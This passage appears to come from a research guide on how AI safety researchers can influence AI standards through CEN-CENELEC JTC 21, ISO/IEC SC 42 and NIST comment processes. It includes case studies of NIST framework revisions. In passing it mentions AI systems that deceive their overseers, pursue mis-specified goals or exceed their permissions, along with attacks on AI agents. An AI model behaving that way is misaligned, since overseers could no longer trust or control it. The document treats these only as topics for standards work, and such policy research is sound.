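3. If the national body objects, the technical management board, which oversees the committees, decides whether the application can proceed.
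4. The participating countries vote.

Liaison status is therefore a poor way around an unsympathetic national body, which can delay an application but not veto it. It also helps to apply early, because when a category C request arrives late in a project, the countries consider what the organisation could still add. They review existing liaisons at least every two years.

Guide 25 is stricter on some points. A JTC 21 liaison must represent a significant part of the European interest in its field and be open to members from every CEN and CENELEC country. National members must also actively want its help. A single university or small nonprofit would struggle to meet these conditions, but a European research project's consortium might meet them, because such projects often have partners in four or more countries. The consortium's liaison status can last as long as the project. Academics applying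 for a European grant, for example for work on testing the robustness of AI systems, could include liaison with JTC 21 in the proposal and budget for the time it takes.

The fee is the smaller part of the cost. In 2022, CEN and CENELEC each charged a liaison organisation €570 a year per committee. A partner organisation paid €5,700 to CEN or €3,420 to CENELEC for access to the governing bodies, plus €570 per committee. The general assemblies set the fees every year, so applicants should ask for current figures. An organisation applies through the CEN-CENELEC Management Centre, which checks that it meets the conditions before the committee and boards decide.

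Liaisons and partners must also ensure their technical input reflects the consensus of their members. A researcher whose result divides those members may find it easier to present it through a national seat, where experts speak for themselves.

JTC 21 had 17 partner and liaison organisations when EN 18286 went to public enquiry in October 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Smith names ETUC (the European Trade Union Confederation), the consumer body ANEC, NoLeFa and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission also lists 5Rights and Algorithm Audit as active civil society participants, but does not say how they joined. None of these groups works mainly on the safety of frontier models. SaferAI, a nonprofit that does, joined through a national delegation.

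### The four organisations with special rights

Four organisations have a stronger position in JTC 21 than other partners because Annex III of the EU's standardisation regulation (Regulation 1025/2012) provides for them. Small Business Standards (SBS) represents small firms, ANEC represents consumers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) represents environmental interests and ETUC represents workers. The EU funds their standards work in all fields. The Commission gives average annual operating grants of about €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. SBS received €1.65 million in action grants.

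CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides from January, lists these organisations' rights. They can join any technical committee or working group without separate approval and can comment at both the public enquiry and the formal vote. They can also publish an "Opinion" for or against a draft, which every voting country sees while the ballot is open but which doesn't affect the count. In its part of the slides, ETUC says it rarely uses this right, which it describes as having "limited teeth".

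The four use their access very differently. According to the European Commission, SBS convenes Working Group 2, which is responsible for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group. ETUC takes part in several and leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, with a co-chair from ANEC. ECOS seems mostly to follow the work from a distance.

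ETUC describes limits that are relevant to anyone hoping to work with one of these groups. It has about 14 to 17 experts for all its standards work, from face masks to AI, and cannot place one in each of the 34 countries whose standards bodies vote. It chooses projects that directly affect workers, match its expertise and need no more years of participation than it can commit to. Its automatic access does not extend to ISO.

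A safety researcher could supply some of that expertise. Evidence that a hiring system fails under slightly changed inputs would suit ETUC, and evidence that a chatbot gives consumers dangerous advice would suit ANEC. This may be quicker than applying for a liaison, because these organisations already have access. But their mandates are to represent workers or consumers, so they are unlikely to spend scarce meeting time on a finding about, say, deceptive behaviour in laboratory tests unless someone shows how it affects those people.

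People without a committee seat can follow the work through the inclusiveness task group's public newsletter. According to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*, the group also planned webinars and workshops to collect suggestions from people unfamiliar with standards. These can help a researcher find the right working group, but the task group does not draft the technical standards, so someone still has to take suggestions to the experts who do.

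### Confidentiality, copyright and publishing the same work

Under CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations, committee participants "should not" make working documents available outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. This wording is milder than a ban, but both CEN-CENELEC and the Commission treat it as a confidentiality rule. Researchers who join a committee should therefore assume that they cannot publish drafts, comment files or meeting papers in a blog post or a paper's appendix.

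A separate rule in CEN-CENELEC's *Code of Conduct for delegates, experts and observers* asks participants not to reveal other participants' identities or employers without their consent when using information from a meeting that is missing from the official minutes. The rule does not stop experts from disclosing their own membership or employer.

Outsiders have challenged this secrecy, so far with little effect. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for one working group's minutes. The Commission replied that it held no documents showing affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. It later explained that the only affiliation visible on the committee's platform is the national body that appointed each expert. The European Ombudsman noted in a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission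 ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the EU's Court of Justice had ordered access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The inquiry ended on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration, though she called for more openness. The committee's rules stay as they are unless CEN and CENELEC change them.

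The copyright rules are less restrictive for authors than the confidentiality rules. National bodies must ensure that their delegates and experts assign CEN or CENELEC the exploitation rights in their contributions, free of charge, worldwide and in all languages. The original copyright holder may still use the contribution for their own purposes, provided this does not harm the exploitation of the common work. A researcher who gives JTC 21 a page from their own paper can therefore keep publishing and teaching from it. A free online handbook that reproduced most of a standard's test procedures would be riskier, even if the researcher had drafted them, because readers could use it instead of buying the standard from a national body.

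A researcher cannot assign copyright that someone else owns, and co-authors, an employer or a journal may hold some or all of the rights in a paper. SC 42 liaison organisations must also accept the ISO/IEC copyright policy for what they submit, including material that others own. The simplest solution is to write a new description of the method for the committee and cite the paper. This avoids most of the problem because copyright protects a paper's wording and figures, not its findings.

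For most researchers, it is best to publish before contributing. A dated preprint written before they see any working document cannot breach the committee's confidentiality. It also meets the first condition for a traceable contribution, which is prior publication. If they contribute first, the earliest record of their idea may be a comment file they are not allowed to share.

Researchers on a working group can still publish, but they should keep their own results separate from the committee's papers. They can report an experiment that a discussion prompted them to run. They should not quote the draft clause that prompted it, at least until the text is public, or name the company whose expert opposed the clause.

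These rules also limit what experts can later prove about their influence. Once a standard is published, they can compare it with their paper and say they sat on the group, but they cannot publish the exchange in which the group accepted their wording. Anyone who wants evidence that outsiders can check should ask the drafters to cite the paper in the standard's bibliography while the text can still be changed.

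## Official rules on starting and commenting on a standard: new work item proposals and public enquiry

At the start of a project, a researcher without a committee seat can try to influence a standard by persuading someone entitled to propose standards to submit a new work item proposal. Near the end, they can comment on a European draft during its public enquiry. A proposal can achieve more because it settles what the standard will cover, but it needs support in several countries. One person can write a comment in a few days.

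### Proposing a standard to SC 42

National standards bodies, SC 42's secretariat, other ISO and IEC committees and category A liaison organisations can propose new work items. Individuals cannot, so most researchers have to convince their country's mirror committee first.

The proposer fills in a form with the planned standard's title and scope, the need for it, its relation to existing standards and the name of a project leader. The participating countries then vote, normally over 12 weeks. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposals out for ballot, including one on emotion-sensing interfaces in vehicle cabins from a JTC 1 committee other than SC 42. Voting on it opened on 12 February and closed on 7 May.

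Under the edition of the ISO/IEC Directives that applied until October 2026, a proposal needed approval from two-thirds of the participating countries that voted, not counting abstentions. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five countries also had to commit experts to the work. A proposer should check both figures in the new edition. The second requirement is probably harder to meet, because voting yes takes a country very little effort, while an expert may spend three years on the project. Before the ballot opens, a researcher can help by finding colleagues in other countries who would accept nomination.

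The proposer should attach a draft, or at least an outline. Whoever writes the first draft chooses the headings and definitions, and later contributors mostly amend it. For example, a team with a procedure for measuring how often AI agents exceed their permissions could attach ten pages with a definition, a test method and a reporting format for the working group to improve. If the team submitted only a one-paragraph scope, the group would have to invent a method or borrow someone else's. The scope needs equal care, since drafters can easily dismiss a later comment that falls outside it.

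SC 42 starts new projects often. By February 2026 it had approved a project on evaluating large language models, ISO/IEC 26200, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The standard is planned to cover testing methods, performance criteria, risk management and security, among other topics. Countries were also voting until 29 April on a proposed project about checking whether an AI system functions correctly. A researcher who works on evaluations may find it easier to seek nomination to an approved project like ISO/IEC 26200 than to propose a competing one.

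SC 42 can register a preliminary work item when a subject is not ready for a full proposal, so that experts can develop the idea first. The November 2025 edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* listed several, including one on what human oversight means for an organisation's governance. Some countries also let the public comment on proposals. In Britain, BSI's page for a European standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, has a form for commenting on the proposal and shows nine comments.

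### The pause on European proposals

CEN's rules for new projects resemble ISO's. They have also required a favourable vote, weighted by country size, and at least five countries willing to take part. However, an AI proposal may not reach a vote.

On 30 September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed the registration of any JTC 21 proposal not directly linked to the Commission's AI request. According to ETUC, the board accepted that some of the delayed proposals met a market need. The pause was to last until the public enquiry on the requested standards ended. In practice, the responsible working group also had to finish resolving the comments before starting new work.

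On those terms, the pause probably still holds in December 2026, because the Commission requested standards on accuracy and robustness and DIN's catalogue lists no draft of either. The condition could also mean that each working group may resume once its own requested standards are finished. The cybersecurity group might then resume before the others, because it is responsible for only one requested standard.

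New titles in JTC 21's programme are weak evidence that the pause has ended. The July 2026 list from Portail Qualité includes two reports that the Commission did not request, on fundamental rights impact assessment and on critical digital infrastructure, but JTC 21 was already working on both in December 2025. A researcher with a European proposal should ask their national body whether JTC 21 can register it yet. If it cannot, they can take the idea to SC 42, since the European board's decision does not apply there.

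### CEN Workshop Agreements and other lighter documents

A research group that cannot get a full standard started may be able to publish a CEN Workshop Agreement (CWA). Any organisation can propose one. A national standards body provides the secretariat, anyone interested can register for the workshop, and the participants approve the text without a vote by countries. This often takes about a year. A CWA is valid for three years, can be renewed once, and must not conflict with a European standard.

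EU-funded research projects often use this route to publish their results. In 2017, SATORI, a project on research ethics, produced CWA 17145, which covers the ethics assessment of research and innovation in general. A similar German procedure produced DIN SPEC 92001, first published in 2019, which sets out quality requirements for AI systems and has a part on robustness.

These documents do not give a presumption of conformity, and JTC 21 can ignore them. They are mainly useful to a researcher as public, dated text that a national body can later attach to a full proposal. CEN normally consults the committee already working in a field before opening a workshop there, so a group planning an AI workshop should approach JTC 21 early.

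Lighter documents may become more useful if EU law changes. In October 2026 the Commission proposed wider use of outside technical specifications, under defined conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It also proposed letting other standards organisations contribute and using interim outputs to support conformity. These are only proposals, so it is too early for a research group to plan a project around them.

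### The Commission's review before public enquiry

The Commission is supposed to assess each draft harmonised standard for the AI Act before the public sees it. It first reviewed all the drafts together in February 2025. About a dozen officials from three units of its digital department and from the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service, took part, using a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for outside consultants.

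In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission describes several of the criteria:

- Requirements should be consistent with EU law, without interpreting it or repeating it unsuitably.
- The wording should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible and suitable for showing objectively that a system complies.
- Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, and not the company's competence or resources.

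The officials' main objections concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and the drafts' structure and scope. According to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter, the Commission told JTC 21 in November that it would assess every requested standard before public enquiry.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, shows how much such a review can change the timetable. The Commission found that the working draft needed a series of improvements before it could qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafting team responded with what ETUC calls a "comprehensive redrafting exercise", planned a new version before Christmas and set aside January to resolve comments. The draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date given in iTeh's *prEN 18282* (2026). ETUC does not list the faults, so outsiders cannot tell how many were technical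 and how many legal.

Formally, the Commission may not dictate a standard's technical content if the standard follows the law and the proper procedure, but its criteria still favour some kinds of research over others. A procedure that specifies the prompts, the number of runs and how to score the answers would have a better chance than a sentence advising providers to "consider deceptive behaviour", which would probably fail the test for clear wording. Researchers should rewrite their methods as procedures of this kind and check that another laboratory gets similar results before offering them to JTC 21.

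### Commenting during public enquiry

Commenters do not have to belong to their national standards body. They send it their comments, usually through its website, and the mirror committee decides which ones to include in the country's response.

National bodies get about 12 weeks to vote and comment, but the public often gets less. The European enquiry on ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, ended on 10 February 2026, but public comments in Lithuania were due by 25 January (LSD, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, 2025). In Finland, the public had 60 days to comment on the risk management draft, from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, *prEN 18228*, 2026). The shorter period presumably gives the mirror committee time to discuss the comments.

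Some consultations run much later. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany took comments on a German and English edition of the same draft from 11 September to 11 November. Before relying on a late deadline, a commenter should ask whether the country has already voted. If it has, the European working group may already be resolving other countries' comments when the new ones arrive.

National bodies sometimes struggle to attract comments. Røise's *Roper varsko om viktig høring* (2026) reported that Standards Norway publicly appealed for comments in June 2026 because Norwegian technology circles had been so quiet. In Lithuania, LSD's *prEN 18282* (2026) showed no comments on the cybersecurity draft while the consultation was open. A well-argued comment should therefore stand out in a small country, but it will face far more competition at the European level, where the enquiry on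 EN 18286 drew 1,288 comments.

### A hypothetical comment on uncertainty intervals

A researcher who wants benchmark scores and other test results to carry uncertainty intervals could request this in a comment on clause 8.4 of the risk management draft, prEN 18228. The clause is titled "Test monitoring and test reporting" in the table of contents, which is included in the free preview, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but does not set the acceptable level itself. Providers must therefore compare their test results with limits they choose themselves, and an imprecise score can make an unsafe system appear to meet those limits.

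The example assumes that clause 8.4 requires a test report but does not require the report to state how precise the results are. A real commenter would check this in the full text, along with clause 8.2 on test plans. The standard comment form has a column for each of the following entries.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Country | Left for the national body |
| Line number | The number printed beside the passage |
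| Clause | 8.4 |
| Paragraph, table or figure | The paragraph on the contents of the test report |
| Type of comment | Technical (the other types are general and editorial) |
| Comment and reason | A provider can report an error rate without showing how precise it is. If a system makes 8 errors in 200 cases, its observed rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0% to 7.7%. The score alone does not show whether the system meets a 5% limit. |
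| Proposed change | Add: "For each performance measure estimated from a sample of test cases, the test report shall include the number of cases, a 95% confidence interval and the method used to calculate it." |
| Drafters' response | Left blank |

The interval in the example uses the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. With 80 errors in 2,000 cases, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 3.2% and just under 5%. The commenter can use this to show that providers could meet the requirement by running larger tests.

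The proposed sentence specifies what "the test report shall include" and does not mention the provider's statistical skills. This fits the Commission's preference for requirements that an assessor can check without judging the provider's competence. The word "shall" marks it as a requirement, since standards use "should" for recommendations.

The commenter should also state that the interval covers chance variation in the choice of test cases, but not the possibility that the benchmark differs from real use or that the model saw the answers in training. If many questions are near-copies of one another, the simple formula gives too narrow an interval.

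The drafters could respond in several ways:

- **Accept it.** The sentence goes into the next version, perhaps with small changes in wording.
- **Accept part of it.** They might require intervals only for results that decide whether a risk is acceptable, which would keep most of the benefit. If they changed "shall" to "should", providers could follow the standard without reporting any intervals.
- **Reject it.** They might argue that no single confidence level suits every test, or that the requirement belongs in the separate standard on accuracy.
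- **Leave it for the next edition.** This can happen even to a good comment if the draft passes and CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains.

A rejection because the point belongs in the accuracy standard would still be useful, since that standard's text is at an early stage. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* names three convenors involved in it, Patrick Bezombes, Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug and Enrico Panai, so the researcher would know whom to approach.

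JTC 21 also lets experts challenge the editor's proposed answers by submitting a reconsideration request, though they may have very little time to do so. When the working group revised its draft on accuracy and robustness in January 2026, experts had until 27 January to submit requests, and the group met to discuss them on 28 and 30 January. An outsider who wants to dispute an answer needs a working-group expert who already understands the argument and can act within days.

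### Enquiry status in December 2026

In February 2026, the trustworthiness standard, prEN 18229, had one part on logging, transparency and human oversight, and another on accuracy and robustness. It now has five parts, one for each subject. Part 2 now covers transparency, but older references to "Part 2" mean accuracy and robustness.

Catalogue entries give dates for most of the drafts. iTeh's *AI Risk Management* (2026) records when the risk management draft went to enquiry, and its *prEN 18229-1* (2026) records the same for the logging draft. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the Serbian deadline for logging. For human oversight, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the date of the British draft, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the German deadline.

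| Draft | Subject | Latest known position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry opened 7 May; German comments closed 11 November | iTeh, DIN |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry opened 7 May; Lithuanian comments closed 14 July | iTeh, LSD |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry opened 28 May; Serbian comments closed 27 July | iTeh, ISS |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German catalogue lists a draft dated January 2027 | DIN |
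| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | British draft issued 30 July; German comments closed 7 October | BSI, DIN |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began 4 August; no draft listed | DIN |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began 4 August; no draft listed | DIN |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; datasets | In development in July | Portail Qualité |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July | Portail Qualité |

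The international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is further ahead. It had reached the final draft stage by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), so it is too late for technical changes. ETUC expects it to at least partly support the AI Act's record-keeping rules, if the Commission assesses it favourably.

The draft standard on transparency looks like the next chance for public comment. DIN issued its drafts on risk management and human oversight about three weeks before the month printed on them, so a draft dated January 2027 could open for comment in Germany in December. Researchers who study model evaluation may care more about the drafts on accuracy and robustness. Experts in the working group can still propose whole clauses for those, so it makes sense to approach one of these experts now rather than wait for the enquiry.

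## Comparing NIST drafts, public comments and final texts

NIST publishes successive drafts of many documents, and often the comments on them, so outsiders can test claims of influence in a way that SC 42 and JTC 21 rarely allow. The basic check is to find a sentence that changed between two versions, then see whether anyone requested that change in a comment submitted between them.

A match can still mislead, because many commenters may ask for the same thing and NIST staff may have planned the change anyway. When NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, it reported about 400 sets of comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. With that many comments, almost any edit will match something that somebody requested. A few further questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

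- Does the new text repeat unusual wording from the comment, or only its topic?
- Did other commenters ask for the same change, and had they talked to each other?
- Did an earlier NIST document already contain the idea?
- How many of the same commenter's requests did NIST turn down?

### A passage on catastrophic risk, 2021 to 2023

NIST began work on the framework with a request for information on 29 July 2021. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, Brown (2021) wrote that one of the greatest challenges was evaluating effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". Brown wanted NIST to cover catastrophic and existential risks, and to address whether increasingly powerful AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended (alignment).

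That December, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) included almost the same passage, with two 20-word stretches identical to Brown's. NIST staff left out existential risk and the mention of "general" AI systems, and added "costly outcomes" beside catastrophic risks. The overlap is not plausibly a coincidence, and a note at the front of the paper credits input from the request for information. The contribution is therefore traceable, although NIST adopted an argument about priorities rather than a research finding.

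Safety groups welcomed the passage, but it lasted only three months. The Future of Life Institute (2022) called it an important step towards making these ideas mainstream. The *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) strongly agreed with the passage.

| Date | Document | What happened to the passage |
|---|---|---|
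| 2021 | Future of Life Institute's answer | Original wording |
| December 2021 | Concept paper | Nearly all of it, without existential risk |
| March 2022 | Initial draft | Gone, though low-probability risks are still mentioned |
| August 2022 | Second draft | The four adjectives return, each paired with its opposite; catastrophic risk becomes a reason to stop development |
| January 2023 | Version 1.0 | Both of these remain; the statement on alignment never returns |

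NIST gave no reason for dropping the passage from the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) suggested that NIST could reinsert the whole passage. The Future of Life Institute asked NIST to restore the idea of catastrophic risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, quoted the dropped passage and asked for more emphasis on catastrophic risks to society.

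In the second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), staff wrote that development and deployment should stop safely where "catastrophic risks are present", until someone has reduced the risks enough. This was arguably stronger than the lost passage, where they had only asked readers to consider such risks. The timing suggests the comments helped. But staff had already named stopping development as a possible outcome of a risk review in the concept paper, and in the initial draft they had asked whether an organisation should build a given system at all. They probably combined their existing idea with the word "catastrophic", which commenters wanted back.

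The groups also had a chance to coordinate, because Barrett publicly invited other people working on AI safety to get in touch about their comments while preparing Berkeley's. Several similar requests may therefore reflect one shared view, and no single group can claim credit for the result. This makes influence harder to measure but does not necessarily reduce it, since NIST staff may be more willing to act on a point that several organisations raise.

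The rest of Brown's wording had less influence on the final text. Brown had singled out unlikely but very serious effects as neglected. Version 1.0 keeps the vocabulary but loses most of that emphasis. It says AI risks can be short-term or long-term, likely or unlikely, local or systemic, and minor or severe, without giving any of them special attention.

GovAI's *Submission to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* proposed a guiding principle on alignment with human values and intentions, and a separate characteristic for misuse and abuse. Neither is among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI listed in version 1.0 of the framework.

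### What NIST took from the Berkeley submissions

Anthony Barrett, then a visiting scholar at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and several colleagues commented at all four stages of the framework's development in 2021 and 2022. In UC Berkeley's first submission, they asked for guidance on events that would have serious consequences for society but that designers might not consider their responsibility.

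Between the initial and second drafts, the group published the research behind its requests. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke, 2022) describes a procedure for identifying and rating severe impacts. Its scale closely follows one in SP 800-30, NIST's general guide to risk assessment, but adds factors that could make an impact catastrophic for society. These include failures that disrupt many essential services at once and systems that cause harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal.

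The Berkeley group was shrewd to build on SP 800-30. The NIST scale in that document already included a "catastrophic adverse effect", so the group could present its request as an extension of existing NIST practice. It made this argument in April and September 2022.

The September letter, UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), is especially useful for tracing requests into the final text because it gives replacement wording for particular passages. The table compares its main requests, and some from April, with NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

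| Berkeley's request | Version 1.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a sentence on emergent risks | Contains the 13 words Berkeley proposed | Adopted |
| Add abuse and misuse to a phrase about adversarial use | "(or abuse or misuse)" | Adopted after two requests |
| Make clear that safety testing comes before deployment | Refers to a system "to be deployed" | Adopted |
| Ask users to identify other beneficial uses of a system | Lists "potentially beneficial uses" | Adopted |
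| Keep the passage on stopping development | Still there, slightly reworded | Kept |
| Measure all identified risks, not only the most significant | Start with the most significant and document what is not measured | Partly adopted |
| Plan responses to all identified risks | Plan responses to high-priority risks | Not adopted |
| Give examples of risk thresholds | No examples | Not adopted |
| Restore the statement on aligning advanced AI | No such statement | Not adopted |

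The evidence that a comment changed the text is strongest for the sentence on emergent risks. NIST's August 2022 draft read "Organizations will want to identify and track emergent risks". Berkeley proposed "Organizations' risk management efforts will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks", and those exact words are in version 1.0. NIST staff are very unlikely to have arrived at them independently. However, the change hardly affects what a company would do.

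The request about testing matters more. The August draft described a "deployed product" shown to be safe, and Berkeley pointed out that readers could take this to mean that testing can wait until after release. NIST changed the wording to refer to a system not yet deployed. This closed a loophole in the guidance, though other careful readers could have spotted the same problem.

NIST sometimes accepted an objection without using the suggested words. In April, Barrett and colleagues questioned a statement that the framework would respond to new risks "rather than enumerating all known risks in advance". They pointed out that the framework did include steps for listing known risks, and suggested a replacement for the second half of the sentence. In the next draft, NIST deleted that half and kept the rest. Searching only for their wording would miss this possible influence.

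A marked-up copy of the August draft that Avanade, a technology consultancy, sent to NIST provides a useful comparison. Avanade's reviewer suggested making clear that a passage on "metrics" meant risk metrics, and version 1.0 does so. The reviewer also objected that prioritising risks did not belong under risk tolerance, and NIST moved the material, including the sentence on catastrophic risks, to a section on prioritisation. But NIST kept the term "privacy-enhanced", which the reviewer thought sounded like a marketing slogan.

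Precise drafting therefore probably contributed a good deal to Berkeley's success, and it worked for a consultancy too. Industry groups were also pleased with the process. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, reported that the second draft included some of its earlier feedback.

NIST did not reply to these requests individually, but the framework's text suggests why it refused one of them. The framework does not set a level of acceptable risk because, according to NIST, that level is "highly contextual" and depends on how the system is used. This only partly answers Berkeley, which had asked for examples, not a universal limit. NIST may have rejected the request for planned responses to every identified risk out of a similar concern for practicality, since version 1.0 warns against spreading scarce resources too thinly. There is no comparable explanation for leaving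 out alignment.

Berkeley also asked for changes to the Playbook, the framework's online companion with suggested actions. NIST staff could either list the Berkeley paper as a reference or copy several pages of adapted guidance on misuse and severe impacts. Berkeley added a note to the paper directing readers from particular parts of the framework to the relevant section. Offering a small option beside a large one is sensible, because staff who have no time to rewrite a section may still have time to add a reference.

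### The Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1

NIST cut text relevant to alignment from the Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework. It released a draft in April 2024 and the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1), in July. It had also consulted a public working group with more than 2,500 members. The final profile credits the working group and public feedback but doesn't give the number of comments.

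In those three months, NIST cut the number of suggested actions from more than 400 to just over 200. It also broadened a risk category from "CBRN Information" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) to "CBRN Information or Capabilities". The new title suits research on what people can do with a model's help, as well as on what facts the model reveals.

Another change went against what many safety researchers would want. The draft's category on "Human-AI Configuration" included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The final definition omits both and covers mainly human reactions, such as relying too much on a system, distrusting it unreasonably or becoming emotionally attached to it.

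NIST limited the final profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and excluded "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". This would explain why the profile leaves out a future system that deceives its overseers, but not why it leaves out mis-specified goals in general. In 2022, the Berkeley group had already given NIST the present-day example of recommendation algorithms that learn to promote extremist content because it increases engagement.

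UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST Request for Information Related to the AI Executive Order*, sent before the April draft, mentions earlier responses by Berkeley researchers to the working group. The draft's language on mis-specified goals resembles the concern they raised in 2022, but by then many researchers used these terms, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

The deletion alone does not show who wanted it. NIST went straight from this draft to the final version, so researchers had no further comment round to object. They should therefore use the first comment period to defend passages they value as well as to request new ones. A short comment that cites experiments would be particularly useful if staff might otherwise consider a risk speculative.

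### The guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1

AI 800-1 is about preventing people from misusing powerful general-purpose models, for example to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the initial draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and a second draft under the same title in January 2025.

NIST confirmed in a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that the second draft included changes based on public comments. The draft also added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. The notice does not link particular changes to particular commenters.

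Organisations with different priorities saw their requests reflected in the second draft. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that advocated for AI safety rules, welcomed several changes, including more detail on when developers should act during a model's life and expanded guidance for other companies in the AI supply chain. The Center was appropriately cautious, saying only that some changes "aligned" with its earlier feedback.

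The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, went further and wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Both organisations could be right. NIST could have expanded its supply-chain guidance in response to safety groups and made its advice more workable for developers of open models in response to the Alliance. But neither statement is enough to trace an individual edit to a particular comment.

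Revisions are difficult to attribute to a single comment. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), for example, criticised the initial draft for treating all these models as alike. It also wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed yet. A revision that adapts the advice to different developers might be a response to the SIIA, the AI Alliance or several others. A researcher would need distinctive wording or a much narrower request to establish a firm link.

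In the second round of comments, the Center for AI Policy put risk thresholds first among the five further changes it requested. Berkeley had asked for example thresholds in 2022 without success, so NIST seems to have been consistently reluctant to provide them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights nonprofit, appreciated that NIST had been more explicit about the limited scope of the guidance, which did not help developers prevent harmful bias. Commenters who want a document to cover another subject may get only a clearer statement of its scope.

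The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank, instead submitted parts of four of its own reports, one still unpublished. This gave NIST a lot of background material, but if NIST later recommended managing risk throughout a model's life, a theme of one of the reports, nobody could easily tell whether the idea came from that report. A researcher who submits a long report should add one or two sentences that NIST staff could paste into the draft.

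Comments on the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST appears not to have published a final version since, so AI 800-1 is best treated as an unfinished draft. A likely reason is that NIST wrote the draft in response to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after the draft's release.

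Commenters who wrote about measuring misuse for AI 800-1 could update their evidence and resubmit it in response to NIST's November 2026 draft on measuring uplift, which deals with a closely related problem.

### Benchmark and agent guidance in 2026

The draft of AI 800-2 that NIST opened for comment early in 2026 is a good baseline for another comparison. It covers how to run automated benchmarks, so researchers can make narrow requests, such as reporting how many times an evaluator ran each test or checking whether a model had seen the questions in training. These are easier to trace than a general call for better safety evaluation. But many evaluation researchers agree on good practice, so if a later version recommended uncertainty intervals, for instance, that alone would not show that any one commenter was responsible.

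Claims about the influence of responses to NIST's January 2026 request on AI agent security need even more caution. Before the comment period ended, Pillsbury told clients to expect NIST's wider initiative on agent standards to cover limits on agents' permissions, testing, and controls against unintended actions. In the request, NIST had already asked about misbehaviour by models that nobody had tampered with. If later guidance covers these subjects, respondents cannot take credit merely because they mentioned them. They would have a better claim if NIST adopted a specific test or an unusual distinction from their answers.

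The May summary of responses is useful evidence of what NIST staff heard, but it contains no guidance for organisations. The November draft of the attack taxonomy shares an author with that summary, but showing a link between the draft and the responses would require evidence from the text itself.

To check whether a public response influenced the November draft, a researcher could list the attacks on agents that were missing from the previous edition, then search the published responses for each. If an attack appeared in one response and in no earlier paper, that would be fairly strong evidence that the response was the source. If the attack was already well known, the literature would be the more likely source.

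### The 2025 instruction to remove adopted text

Text that makes it into a final NIST document may not stay there. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework and eliminate references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, NIST's framework website still listed a revised version as "in progress" and carried the 2023 executive summary with a notice that the pages might change.

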